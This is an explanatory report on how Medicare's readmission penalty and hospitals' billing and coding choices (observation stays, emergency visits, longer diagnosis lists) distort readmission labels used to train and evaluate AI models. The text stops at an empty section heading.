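# Outcome labels produced by institutions that are rewarded or penalised on them: how far they stay valid for training and evaluating AI

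## What are outcome labels, and how does Medicare's readmission penalty produce them?

An outcome label is the recorded result that developers train a machine-learning model to predict, or against which they score it. For example, a lender's model of default is trained on records of who repaid past loans, and a hospital's model of readmission is trained on bills that show which past patients came back. Developers seldom observe these outcomes themselves. They rely on records that other organisations wrote for their own purposes, and those organisations often gain or lose money depending on what they record. Whether the labels stay valid for training and testing AI depends on how these financial incentives affect the records. Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, provides an unusually well-studied case. Since October 2012, it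 has cut its payments to hospitals whose patients return too often.

For example, a 76-year-old woman might go home after five days in hospital with heart failure, then return twelve days later, short of breath again. If the doctor in the emergency department admits her as an inpatient, Medicare will record a readmission. The doctor may instead keep her under observation for two nights, possibly on the same ward and with the same drugs. The hospital then bills her care as outpatient treatment, and Medicare records no readmission. It also records none if she gets a diuretic through a drip and goes home the same evening. In all three cases, she needed hospital care within two weeks of discharge.

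That need is the true outcome, the event that the label ought to record. The label is the entry that marks the patient as readmitted or not. The hospital is the label producer, since its doctors choose the kind of stay and its billing staff write the claim. Its stake is what it gains or loses by the entry. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calculates each hospital's readmission rate, but from the claims that hospitals send. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the agency's summary of the scheme, hospitals get 30 days each year to check the calculation, but they cannot correct the underlying claims or add new ones during that time. The label is therefore settled earlier, by the decisions of the hospital's doctors and billing staff.

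The label "not readmitted" also includes patients who did not recover. In *The effects of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2018), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, computed readmission rates by rules that closely follow the agency's own. Patients who died within 30 days of discharge stayed in the count. A patient who dies at home on the ninth day without being readmitted therefore has the same label as one who recovers.

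### Five ways a recorded rate can fall

Suppose a hospital's recorded readmission rate for heart failure drops from 22% to 19% in three years. At least five things could have caused the drop, alone or in combination.

| How the rate falls | Hospital example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | A nurse rings the woman two days after discharge, finds that she never collected her tablets, and she stays well. | Her health |
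| Reclassification | She comes back breathless, and the hospital records two nights of observation. | The category of her return |
| Selection | A clinic treats her first episode without admitting her, so there is no stay from which to count 30 days. | Whether she is in the data |
| Coding drift | The hospital begins to list the kidney disease and diabetes that it used to leave out, and its rate, after adjustment for how sick its patients look, goes down. | The description of her illness |
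| False entry | A clerk enters her emergency return as a planned one. | The truth of the record |

Only real improvement leaves the label's meaning unchanged, so a model trained on records from three years earlier can be validly tested on the new ones. Reclassification changes the meaning, because some patients now labelled "not readmitted" would earlier have been labelled "readmitted", with the same illness and much the same treatment. Coding drift can distort a hospital's score even if no patient's label changes, because the score depends on how many readmissions would be expected among patients as sick as the hospital's.

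Selection is harder to interpret because it can raise or lower the recorded rate. The rate falls if the patients who drop out of the data are those most likely to return. If the mild cases drop out, the remaining patients are sicker on average and the raw rate rises, even if the hospital's care is improving.

None of the four distortions requires intent. A doctor may put a patient under observation, without thinking of the penalty, because she does not look ill enough to admit. A new billing program may prompt staff for diagnoses that they used to skip. Better outpatient drugs may keep mild cases out of hospital. Even a false entry can be a typing mistake, though mistakes in both directions would roughly cancel out. They lower a rate only if more of them push it down than up. Staff who recheck the entries that cost money and let the others through will create that imbalance, even if they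 don't mean to deceive anyone.

Financial incentives other than the penalty can also lower readmission counts. In 2010, the year Congress passed the penalty, Medicare's recovery audit contractors began work. These private firms look for improper payments, and MedPAC reports that they kept between 9% and 12.5% of what they recovered. Short inpatient stays made good targets, because an auditor could argue that the patient had never needed admission. The value of denied claims rose from $60 million in 2010 to $2.1 billion in 2012, and hospitals responded in part by placing their less severely ill patients under observation. A hospital that did this to protect its payments from auditors could also lower its readmission count, whatever its managers thought of the penalty.

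Gaming has a narrower meaning, which is deliberately changing the recorded value without improving the true outcome. Researchers still dispute how much of it the readmission penalty provoked. Motive matters less to someone using the labels, because a model trained on reclassified returns to hospital learns from the same wrong entries whether or not a manager planned them. It matters more in choosing a remedy, because an auditor looking for fraud will find no one at fault if the entries changed through an honest shift in medical practice.

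The five ways classify changes in records rather than hospitals, so one hospital can fit more than one. A hospital that opens an observation unit with its own heart-failure nurse may send some patients home in better shape than an admission would have, and merely relabel others. Both effects lower its readmission rate, and they can't be separated using the rate alone.

### What Medicare counts

In *The Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2010), Congress ordered the health secretary to reduce payments to hospitals with excess readmissions. The resulting Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP) took effect on 1 October 2012, the start of federal fiscal year 2013. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways) and planned hip and knee replacement in fiscal 2015, and coronary bypass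 surgery in fiscal 2017, according to the Nebraska Hospital Association's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (2024). The maximum penalty rose from 1% of a hospital's base Medicare inpatient payments in the first year to 2% in the second and 3% from fiscal 2015, according to *Aiming for Fewer Hospital U-turns*, a guide from the health-policy research group KFF.

A readmission is an unplanned inpatient stay within 30 days of discharge from the index admission, the first hospital stay. CMS says in its answers to common questions about the programme that the stay counts whatever the diagnosis and whichever hospital admits the patient. If the woman with heart failure breaks her hip in the fourth week and an ambulance takes her to a hospital across town, the readmission still counts against the hospital that treated her heart. A hospital therefore cannot improve its rate by steering returning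 patients elsewhere, but the label also covers many events that better heart care would not have prevented.

The online appendix to *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2020) gives some of the finer rules. Atul Gupta, an economist, adapted the program code of the Yale team that does this work for CMS. A single stay can count as both a readmission and a new index admission. If a patient leaves hospital on 20 September after heart failure and is admitted again on 5 October with pneumonia, the second stay is a readmission for the heart-failure group and an index admission for the pneumonia group. If she had come back with heart failure, the second stay would have been a readmission only. A patient who returns three times within the 30 days adds no more to the hospital's penalty than one who returns once, because CMS penalises the probability of any readmission, not the number of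 them.

CMS leaves out planned readmissions. MedPAC lists organ transplants, maintenance chemotherapy and rehabilitation among them, along with 59 procedures that count as possibly planned unless certain diagnoses accompany them. Gupta reports that these exemptions cover fewer than 5% of readmissions, so a hospital that recorded emergencies as planned stays would soon stand out. CMS also excludes some index admissions, including those where the patient leaves against medical advice and those where the hospital admits a patient for a heart attack and discharges them the same day, on the reasoning that the patient probably did not have one.

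The exclusion of observation stays matters most for the label's validity. CMS counts only inpatient stays, and observation is billed as outpatient care, so an observation stay can be neither an index admission nor a readmission. Choosing observation over admission can therefore distort the data in two ways. If a doctor places a returning patient under observation, her label changes from "readmitted" to "not readmitted", which is reclassification. If the doctor does this at her first visit, she never enters the data, which is selection.

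### From the count to the money

CMS bases the penalty on a hospital's excess readmission ratio for each target condition, not on its raw readmission rate. The ratio is the hospital's predicted readmissions divided by its expected readmissions. Health Policy Alternatives' *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a consultancy's digest of the current rules, describes the method. CMS fits a hierarchical logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates each patient's probability of readmission from age, recorded illnesses and the hospital that treated her. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities these patients would have at an average hospital, and the predicted number is the sum of their probabilities at the hospital in question.

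Suppose a hospital has 500 heart-failure patients, and patients like them are readmitted 20% of the time at an average hospital. The expected number of readmissions is then 100. If the model predicts 108 at this hospital, the ratio is 108 / 100, or 1.08.

CMS calculates a hospital's "predicted" readmissions by blending its own count with the national mean, because a small hospital can have a bad year by chance. The smaller the hospital, the more weight the national mean gets. In an example from MedPAC, a hospital with 20 expected and 24 actual readmissions has an adjusted figure of 22, which removes half of its excess. CMS therefore bases the penalty on an estimate that can differ from the number of readmissions that actually occurred.

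Medicare adjusts the expected number of readmissions for how sick the patients were, using diagnoses that the hospital recorded. Without this risk adjustment, any hospital that took the hardest cases would lose money for doing so. But if the hospital in the example began to record its patients' other illnesses more fully while its competitors did not, its expected readmissions might rise from 100 to 108, and the ratio would fall to about 1 even though the same patients returned.

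The penalty follows from the ratios. In Gupta's appendix the formula, for the years before fiscal 2019, is:

penalty rate in year t + 2 = (1 / B) × Σₖ max[0, rₖ − 1] × bₖ

Here k runs over the target conditions, and rₖ, the excess readmission ratio, is the hospital's risk-adjusted readmission rate for condition k relative to the average hospital. bₖ is Medicare's base payments to the hospital for patients with that condition during a three-year evaluation period ending in year t, and B is the total for all conditions. Base payments exclude extra money for training doctors and for treating many poor patients, and make up about 80% of Medicare's payments to the average hospital. CMS then cuts the hospital's base payments for all Medicare patients in year t + 2 by the penalty rate, whatever their illness.

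If Medicare pays $10,000 for each of the 500 heart-failure stays in the example, it pays $5 million for the condition. The hospital's ratio of 1.08 exceeds 1 by 0.08, and 0.08 × $5 million is $400,000. If the hospital's base payments for all conditions total $100 million, it loses 0.4% of them, well below the 3% cap.

This leaves out several adjustments. The other target conditions would add to the total if their ratios were too high, and a condition with fewer than 25 cases would drop out. The penalty applies to a later year's payments, which may be larger or smaller than $100 million. Since fiscal 2019, the threshold has been the median ratio of a hospital's peer group instead of 1. The 21st Century Cures Act directed CMS to compare each hospital with others that treat a similar share of patients on both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Quality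 Reporting Center (2023), in slides for hospitals, describes five groups of similar size, each with its own median ratio for each condition. If the median in our hospital's group were 1.03, the excess would fall to 0.05 and the cut to 0.25%. Finally, the neutrality modifier scales the penalties to keep total Medicare payments the same as they would have been under the older method.

The hospital's eight excess readmissions cost it $400,000, or $50,000 each, which is five times what Medicare pays for one of these stays. According to MedPAC, this multiplier equals 1 divided by the national readmission rate for the condition, so it is 5 at a rate of 20% and 25 for hip and knee replacement, where only about 4% of patients are readmitted. MedPAC approved of the direction of the incentive but thought the penalty might be too large in some cases, and warned that a larger multiplier brings a greater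 risk of distorting clinical decisions.

MedPAC put all the penalties for 2017 at $526 million, or 0.3% of Medicare's payments to hospitals. The penalty is a small share of a hospital's revenue, but it is several times the price of the stay that triggers it. Pressure on the label comes mostly from the penalty's size relative to that stay, because a doctor or a billing clerk deals with one patient at a time.

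That pressure also varies by hospital and condition. The formula has a floor of zero for each condition, so a hospital that does well on pneumonia earns no bonus and cannot use the surplus to offset a poor result on heart failure. Gupta expects hospitals to leave a strong department alone and work on the weak ones. A hospital has a great deal to gain from one fewer readmission if it is just above the threshold, but almost nothing if it is far below. If this pressure distorts records, the distortion should be concentrated in certain hospitals and conditions, and a researcher who estimates one average error across all hospitals could easily miss it.

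The formula also gives the same result for different kinds of success. Our hospital could escape its heart-failure penalty by keeping somewhat more than eight patients well enough to stay at home, or by recording the same number of returning patients as under observation. The number is more than eight because the formula blends the hospital's result with the national mean. Either way, the ratio would be the same, and so would the money, apart from the cost of the nurse.

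### Where the programme stands

The penalties for fiscal 2027 took effect on 1 October 2026. Parduhn (2026), in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*, counts 2,334 penalised hospitals, or 80%, against 2,304, or 78%, a year earlier, and calls the trend worrying. I would not infer much about the quality of care from this rise. MedPAC's figures imply that 78% of hospitals were also penalised in 2017. Comparing hospitals with their peers also ensures that many are penalised however good care becomes, because about half of each peer group lies above the median for any one condition. If a hospital's six results were independent coin tosses, 63 hospitals in 64 would be above the median on at least one. The real share is lower partly because results within a hospital tend to be correlated and partly because many hospitals have too few cases of some conditions.

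This year's penalties are also the first to use data on patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that now cover more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). Previously, the readmission measures excluded patients who joined such a plan. Including them is a case of selection by CMS rather than by hospitals. CMS also cut the evaluation period from three years to two. A developer who trained a model on hospitals' ratios from before and after the change would find a break in the series that doesn't reflect any change in the quality of care.

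RISE Health's *CMS issues final rule for inpatient, long-term care hospitals* reports that, after public comment, CMS left out Medicare Advantage data when it adds up payments for excess readmissions. The newly counted Medicare Advantage patients can therefore raise or lower a hospital's readmission ratio, but the dollar amounts CMS uses to weight that ratio still come only from traditional Medicare.

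CMS will next add sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, to the penalty. It will send hospitals confidential reports on their sepsis readmissions for fiscal 2028 and 2029, and the measure will affect payment from fiscal 2030. According to the timetable in Health Policy Alternatives' digest, the first sepsis penalties will be based on records from July 2026 to June 2028, which hospitals are writing now. For the first three conditions, by contrast, CMS based the opening penalties largely on records that hospitals had already written when the law passed. The first confidential sepsis report covers July 2024 to June 2026, before CMS made the rule final, so researchers should have two years of sepsis records from before this particular penalty was at stake.

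Several commenters on the proposal objected that sepsis is a broad diagnosis without an agreed definition, and some asked CMS to wait until there was one. CMS replied that complete uniformity was unnecessary and that the measure had been rigorously tested. The definition affects the labels because the measure covers patients whose principal diagnosis is sepsis. Two hospitals that distinguish sepsis from a bad infection differently will include different patients, even if their patients have the same illnesses and readmissions.

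## How much of the fall in readmissions was patients recorded under another category?

A little over half of the recorded fall in readmissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia probably reflects patients who still returned to hospital but whose stays the hospital billed as observation. This estimate compares the 15 months before the law with the first years of penalties, and it depends on which stays researchers count.

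Sheehy, Locke and colleagues (2023) note in *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* that a return counts as a readmission only if both stays are inpatient, so recording a stay as observation can remove it from the numerator (the returns) or the denominator (the index admissions) of the readmission rate.

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 heart-failure inpatients in each of two years, and 230 of each year's patients return within 30 days. The two years differ only in the category doctors assign to the returning patients.

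| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Index admissions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who return | 230 | 230 |
| Returns under observation | 10 | 25 |
| Returns as inpatients | 220 | 205 |
| Recorded readmission rate | 22.0% | 20.5% |

The recorded rate falls by 1.5 points, though no fewer patients came back.

Moving patients out of the denominator has a less predictable effect on the rate. In a third year, the doctors treat 40 of the 1,000 first episodes under observation, and nothing else changes, so 230 people still return. Those 40 patients no longer count as index admissions, and their returns no longer count as readmissions. If they are mild cases and only 4 come back as inpatients, the recorded rate is 201 out of 960, or 20.9%, and the hospital looks slightly worse than the year before. If they are frail and 12 come back as inpatients, the rate is 193 out of 960, or 20.1%, and the hospital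 looks better.

### The fall with observation stays put back

Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, measured both effects in a 20% sample of Medicare claims from 2008 to 2015. The sample included 8.9 million index hospitalisations, about 1.4 million of them for the three conditions that the HRRP first targeted. They calculated the 30-day readmission rate twice, once by CMS's definition and once with observation stays counted both as first stays and as returns, and adjusted the rates for age, sex, recorded illnesses, main diagnosis and hospital. Their baseline ran from January 2009 to March 2010, and their penalty period from October 2012 to December 2015.

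Readmissions might have fallen without any penalty, so the researchers also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one to estimate an effect. The unaffected group was patients with nontarget conditions. The researchers dropped 18 diagnosis groups whose readmissions had not moved in parallel with those of the target conditions before the law, because they could not use such groups to estimate what would have happened without it.

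| | Inpatient stays only | Observation stays included |
|---|---|---|
| Target conditions, baseline | 22.14% | 23.32% |
| Target conditions, penalty period | 20.65% | 22.66% |
| Change, target conditions | −1.48 points | −0.66 points |
| Change, nontarget conditions | −1.13 points | −0.76 points |
| Difference-in-differences | −0.35 points | +0.10 points |

Counting observation stays shrinks the fall in readmissions for target conditions by 55%. By CMS's definition, the penalty appears to have lowered readmissions by 0.35 points (95% confidence interval −0.59 to −0.11), or about 40,000 hospitalisations a year. With observation stays counted, the estimate is an increase of 0.10 points (−0.14 to 0.33), so the data do not show an effect in either direction. Even by CMS's definition, three quarters of the fall also occurred in conditions that carried no penalty. The study could not establish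 whether hospitals improved care for everyone in response to the penalty or readmissions were falling for other reasons.

Growth in returns under observation can account for about half of the fall in readmissions, because the fall was small. Observation stays were rare, making up 2.3% of hospitalisations for target conditions at baseline and 4.4% in the penalty period. Among target patients discharged from an inpatient stay at baseline, 23.44% came back under either label and 22.14% came back as inpatients, so 1.30% came back only under observation. In the penalty period, the first two figures were 22.72% and 20.65%, so 2.07% came back only under observation. These returns therefore grew by 0.77 percentage points while inpatient returns fell by 1.48.

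For the target conditions, nearly all of the correction comes from counting observation stays as returns to hospital, which cuts the fall in readmissions from 1.48 points to 0.72. Counting them as first stays too reduces it only slightly more, to 0.66.

The difference-in-differences estimate changes little when observation stays are counted only as returns, from −0.35 to −0.31. (The interval printed beside the new estimate does not contain it, so its statistical significance is unclear.) The apparent effect of the penalty disappears only when observation stays also count as first stays, because this changes the result for the comparison group, nontarget conditions. Observation grew from 14.1% to 21.3% of nontarget hospitalisations. About 14% of these observation patients return within 30 days, against 19% of nontarget inpatients. As more of these lower-risk patients left the inpatient group,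 those who remained were on average more likely to return, which hid part of the improvement in nontarget conditions. When observation patients are included, the nontarget fall grows from 0.42 points to 0.76. Counting observation stays as first stays therefore corrects for selection, while counting them as returns corrects for reclassification.

The selection correction assumes that hospitals would once have admitted the patients they now observe. If doctors would instead have sent those patients home from the emergency department, including them dilutes the nontarget rate with people who were unlikely to return, and the comparison understates the penalty's effect. The team repeated the analysis with only those nontarget conditions in which observation made up less than 10% of stays, where dilution should matter less. They got almost the same result, which makes this problem less worrying.

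Another check compared hospitals that face the HRRP penalty with exempt hospitals, which include small rural "critical access" hospitals, federal hospitals and those in Maryland. Readmissions for target conditions fell more at the exempt hospitals, by 0.49 points excluding observation stays and 0.50 including them. This is weak evidence about the penalty's effect because exempt hospitals are an unusual group, but it suggests that the case against a large effect doesn't depend only on observation stays.

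### Why an earlier study found no link

Zuckerman and colleagues at the US health department and Harvard (2016) concluded that observation stays could not explain any important part of the fall in readmissions. They followed monthly rates at 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. If hospitals were placing returning patients under observation instead of readmitting them, the hospitals that increased observation stays most should also have cut readmissions most. Among 2,936 hospitals between April 2010 and October 2012, the correlation between the two changes was −0.03, which is close to zero.

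The timing also did not fit the explanation that patients were recorded under another category. Readmissions for target conditions fell by 0.017 percentage points a month before the law passed in March 2010 and by 0.103 points a month afterwards. The rise in returns under observation hardly changed pace, going from 0.020 points a month before the law to 0.025 after it.

Zuckerman counted observation only when it followed an inpatient stay, which is the usual explanation for the conflict. Sheehy, Kaiksow and colleagues (2021), in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program and Observation Hospitalizations*, point out that MedPAC's study did the same, so both analyses left out patients whose first stay was under observation. This omission matters for the comparison with nontarget conditions, but it can't be the main reason for the disagreement over the target conditions, because Sabbatini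 and colleagues found that first stays made a difference of only 0.06 points there.

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Sabbatini and colleagues asked how much of the total fall remains once observation stays are counted. Zuckerman asked whether observation stays rose at the hospitals, and at the time, we would expect if hospitals were deliberately substituting them for readmissions. Steady growth in observation stays at all hospitals could account for much of the total fall without showing that pattern. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*, attribute most of the growth to payment audits and clinical advances, which would affect hospitals whether or not they feared a readmission penalty.

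In Zuckerman's data, the readmission rate for target conditions fell by 3.7 points between the first year and the last, from 21.5% to 17.8%. The share of patients who returned under observation rose by 2.1 points, from 2.6% to 4.7%, which could account for up to 57% of the fall. This is an upper limit because some patients had both kinds of return, but it is close to the 55% that Sabbatini and colleagues found using a different method.

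A correlation near zero is compatible with this. Suppose that, for every hundred stays, each hospital in the country moves two returning patients from admission to observation, while its readmissions also rise or fall for unrelated reasons. The shift lowers the national readmission rate by two points, but it produces no correlation because it is the same at hospitals with large and small falls in readmissions. Chance could also hide a modest correlation, since the average hospital had about 25 target-condition stays a month and one patient therefore changes its monthly rate by four points.

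Some evidence links falling readmissions to greater use of observation at the hospitals with the largest falls. *Outcomes of Heart Failure Admissions Under Observation Versus Short Inpatient Stay* cites an analysis of Medicare data on the tenth of hospitals whose readmissions fell most between 2011 and 2012. These hospitals increased their use of observation after discharge by an average of 25%, while Zuckerman's figures imply a national rise of about 10% a year. Some hospitals may have recorded returning patients as under observation instead of readmitted, even if the average hospital did not. But hospitals picked for an extreme result in a single year tend to include many that were lucky.

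Sabbatini and colleagues found that readmissions for target conditions fell faster after Congress passed the law, by an extra 0.41 points a year when they counted only inpatient stays and 0.39 when they included observation stays. Zuckerman also found that inpatient and observation returns combined fell between 2010 and 2012. Observation stays therefore explain much of the fall over the whole period, but not why it sped up in 2010.

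### Patients who came back and went home the same day

Emergency department doctors treat some returning patients and send them home, and these visits, like observation stays, don't count as readmissions. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, which covers California, Florida and New York from 2010 to 2014, reports that 89% of patients with an unplanned admission entered hospital through the emergency department.

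*Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions* (Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues, 2019) counted all three kinds of return after 3.0 million Medicare stays for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia between January 2012 and September 2015. It estimated the monthly change in returns per 100 discharges, adjusted for the patients' age, sex, race and illnesses.

| Return within 30 days | Monthly change per 100 discharges |
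|---|---|
| Inpatient readmission | −0.023 |
| Observation stay | +0.022 |
| Emergency visit, then home | +0.023 |
| All returns | +0.023 |

The rise in observation stays almost exactly offset the fall in readmissions, and emergency visits also rose. As a result, total returns increased by about one per 100 discharges over the whole period. When the team counted only each patient's first return, as CMS does, the total still rose by 0.016 a month.

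The emergency figures also bear on the assumption behind the selection correction. Emergency visits that ended with the patient going home increased at the same pace as observation stays. We would expect those visits to fall if observation had grown mainly by taking in patients who would never have been admitted, because doctors used to treat those patients and send them home. The increase is evidence against that explanation but not proof, since the total number of emergency visits may also have risen.

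Wadhera and colleagues had no comparison group, so their result can't establish what the penalty caused. Their data begin in 2012, after the steepest part of the fall, so they don't cover 2010 or 2011. An emergency visit also doesn't always mean that a patient's recovery failed. A patient who comes back with a rash from new tablets may not have needed hospital care, unlike one who needs a diuretic through a drip. The researchers acknowledge that the trend could be good news, if patients were returning with milder illness that doctors could safely treat without admission.

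The same shift appears among patients the HRRP does not cover, for whom hospitals had no HRRP penalty to avoid. Nuckols (2017), in *Returns to Acute Care Within 30 Days After Hospitalization*, found that total returns among Medicaid patients rose from 31.0% to 32.1%. Their readmissions stayed at 18.7%, and the increase came from observation and emergency visits. Total returns among uninsured patients also rose, from 18.8% to 20.1%.

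In Wadhera and colleagues' data, observation stays after discharge rose faster among non-white patients (0.029 a month per 100 discharges) than among white patients (0.021), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Total returns rose at about the same rate in both groups. The label "not readmitted" was therefore coming to include returning non-white patients a little faster than returning white patients.

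### How many returns are missing, and from which hospitals

Trends don't show how many returns the penalty leaves out at any one time. Sheehy and colleagues counted them using every traditional Medicare claim from January to November 2014 for heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The HRRP's rules left out 155,553 (18%) of 876,033 rehospitalisations within 30 days because the first stay, the return or both were under observation. Across all diagnoses, the share left out was 23%.

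Among the pairs of stays that included observation, 53% were an inpatient stay followed by an observation stay, 34% were the reverse, and 13% were two observation stays. Nearly half therefore began with an observation stay, and a study that follows only discharged inpatients would miss them. The shift to observation also affected first admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports an analysis by Figueroa and colleagues in which a rise in observation stays offset 75% of the national decrease in hospitalisations that good outpatient care should prevent.

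The 18% figure depends on the definitions used. Sheehy and colleagues classed 11% of first stays for these conditions as observation, whereas Sabbatini and colleagues found 4.4% for their three target conditions in the penalty period. Part of the gap arises because only the larger figure includes chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for which hospitals use observation more often. The two teams also used different rules to identify observation stays in the bills. Researchers who want to add the missing cases back have no single agreed way to find them.

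More recent data come from one Milwaukee health system. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) examined 76,936 admissions there for target conditions between 2015 and 2023. Of 11,633 returns within 30 days, 19.8% were emergency visits and 7.5% were observation stays, so about 27% did not count as readmissions. The corresponding share was 36% in Wadhera and colleagues' national data from 2012 to 2015. The Milwaukee study pooled nine years and included more conditions, so its lower figure does not show that the problem is shrinking. The study also excluded patients whose first stay was under observation.

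Hospitals vary widely in how often they use observation, so leaving these stays out of the returns can change hospitals' rankings as well as lower their readmission rates. Sabbatini, Parrish and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Performance Under Alternative Readmission Measures Incorporating Observation Stays*, found that observation made up between 0% and 41.7% of a hospital's stays in 2017. Across 2,586 hospitals, the average readmission rate was 16.6% by CMS's hospital-wide definition, 18.5% with observation counted among the returns, and 17.9% with observation counted among first stays as well. Including observation among first stays lowers the rate because patients discharged from observation come back less often, as in the mild version of the worked example.

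Switching from the first definition to the last would move 14.9% of the hospitals from fewer readmissions than expected to more, or the reverse. Hospitals that treat many poor patients or rely heavily on observation would do significantly worse.

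## How much of the fall came from changes in diagnosis coding?

Readmissions began to fall faster in 2010. Longer lists of diagnoses may explain up to half of that acceleration, though two later studies put their share close to zero. The longer lists made the same patients look sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions looked like a better result. Observation stays do not explain the acceleration.

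Researchers who follow readmissions over time usually adjust the rate for how sick the patients were:

adjusted rate = average rate × (observed readmissions / expected readmissions)

The adjusted rate for a month is the average rate over the whole study period, multiplied by that month's observed rate and divided by its expected rate. A statistical model predicts the expected rate from the patients' age, sex and recorded illnesses. Suppose the average, observed and expected rates are all 20%, so the adjusted rate is also 20%. If hospitals begin to list illnesses more fully, the model may predict that 21% of the same kind of patients will return. The adjusted rate then falls to 20% × 20/21, or 19.05%, even though the same share of patients came back.

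The model's predictions are off because it gives a recorded illness the same weight every year, even when hospitals change which cases they record. Suppose hospitals used to record kidney disease only when it was severe. Patients with that diagnosis were often readmitted, so the model gives it a lot of weight. When hospitals start recording mild cases too, the model predicts a higher risk for those patients, although they are no more likely to be readmitted than before. Fitting the model to all the years together reduces the weight, but the model then predicts too few readmissions in the early years and too many in the later ones.

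The penalty is partly protected from this error because CMS compares each hospital with others over the same period. If every hospital lengthened its diagnosis lists at the same pace, the ratios would hardly move. A nationwide change in coding therefore mainly distorts estimates of the trend.

Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) looked for such a change in 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014, at 3,259 hospitals subject to the HRRP and 1,115 exempt ones. According to *Hospital readmission reduction*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, secondary diagnoses (illnesses listed besides the main reason for the stay) rose by 39% at HRRP hospitals and by 20% at exempt ones. The team attributed 63% of the fall in adjusted readmissions to the rise in recorded severity.

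That 63% includes any rise in recorded severity, whether patients were sicker or hospitals recorded their conditions more fully. Andrew Ryan, one of the researchers, pointed out that hospitals may have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many after it. In that case, the later records are more accurate, and the error comes from comparing them with the earlier ones.

The gap between 39% and 20% is also weaker evidence about the penalty than it looks. The exempt hospitals were small critical access hospitals, which Medicare reimburses for their costs, so listing more diagnoses earns them little under any scheme. The larger hospitals had a reason besides the penalty to list more diagnoses, because in 2008 Medicare introduced payment groups that pay more for sicker patients. Brown University's *Quality of care at rural hospitals may not differ as much as reported* (2020)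 describes a similar problem with death rates, where differences in coding made critical access hospitals look worse than they were.

### A claim form with more room

*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that much of the rise came from a change in the electronic format of Medicare claims. Until the end of 2010, most hospitals used a format that held nine diagnoses, plus a tenth normally reserved for the external cause of an injury. CMS encouraged them to switch by January 2011 to a new format that held 25, and made the switch compulsory a year later. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% listed eleven or more.

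To measure the effect, the team calculated two risk scores for each of 7 million index admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. One used every diagnosis on the patient's hospital claims from the previous year, and the other used only the first nine on each claim. The table gives the yearly change in the adjusted readmission rate, in percentage points.

| Period | All diagnoses | First nine only |
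|---|---|---|
| Before the law (January 2007 to March 2010) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| Law passed, no penalties yet (April 2010 to September 2012) | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Penalties in force (October 2012 to November 2014) | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Change in trend after the law | −1.04 | −0.54 |

Holding the number of diagnoses constant reduces the change in trend by 48%. The first column closely matches the fall that Zuckerman and colleagues reported after the law, which comes to 1.24 points a year. The longer form could therefore account for about half of the acceleration that observation stays did not explain.

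The claim form changed almost overnight, but its effect on the adjusted rate built up over months because the risk score is based on the previous year of claims. For a patient admitted in June 2011, about six months of those claims were in the old format and six in the new. By early 2012, nearly all the claims were in the new format. On a graph, this gradual effect looks like steady improvement by hospitals between the passing of the law and the first penalties.

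Several details suggest that the extra diagnoses came more from the change in the form than from gaming. The share of admissions with eight diagnoses or fewer hardly changed, although hospitals that wanted to make their patients look sicker could have added diagnoses to short lists too. Only the lists that had been at the limit grew. They grew within two months of that change, whereas hospitals had been under the new law since March 2010. When the penalties began and the motive was strongest, the gap between the two scores stopped widening and even narrowed slightly.

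The rules also made this kind of gaming harder. CMS leaves many diagnoses that appear only during the index admission out of its risk adjustment, partly because some are complications of the care itself. To raise a patient's expected risk, a hospital would have had to record more diagnoses on her earlier claims, before it knew she would return with a target condition.

Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness*, looked for a jump at the same date, 1 January 2011, in 48 million discharges for all diagnoses. They grouped the secondary diagnoses into broad types of illness. The average number of types per patient rose by 17.7% for the penalised conditions and by 17.9% for the rest. If hospitals had been responding to the penalty, the rise should have been larger for the penalised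 conditions. Patients' ages, which don't depend on how hospitals code diagnoses, did not jump.

The same study also has the best evidence that some of the extra coding was intentional. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic health records, the number of recorded illness types rose by 0.195 per patient for the penalised conditions and fell by 0.016 for the others. A new file format can't easily explain that difference. Sukul and colleagues suspect that the penalty gave hospitals a reason to record more illnesses and that the new software gave them a way to do it. But they counted diagnoses on the claim for the current stay, and CMS would ignore many of those when it adjusted the readmission rate for that stay, so the benefit to the hospital is uncertain.

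In the same study, the extra diagnoses did little to help predict who would return, though they may all have been true. The C statistic is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not, so a coin toss scores 50%. For the penalised conditions, adding recorded illnesses to the model raised its C statistic from 56.2% to 60.3% before the change of form, and from 56.3% to 61.3% afterwards. The fifteen additional diagnosis slots therefore improved the C statistic by only about one percentage point.

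### The part that the form does not explain

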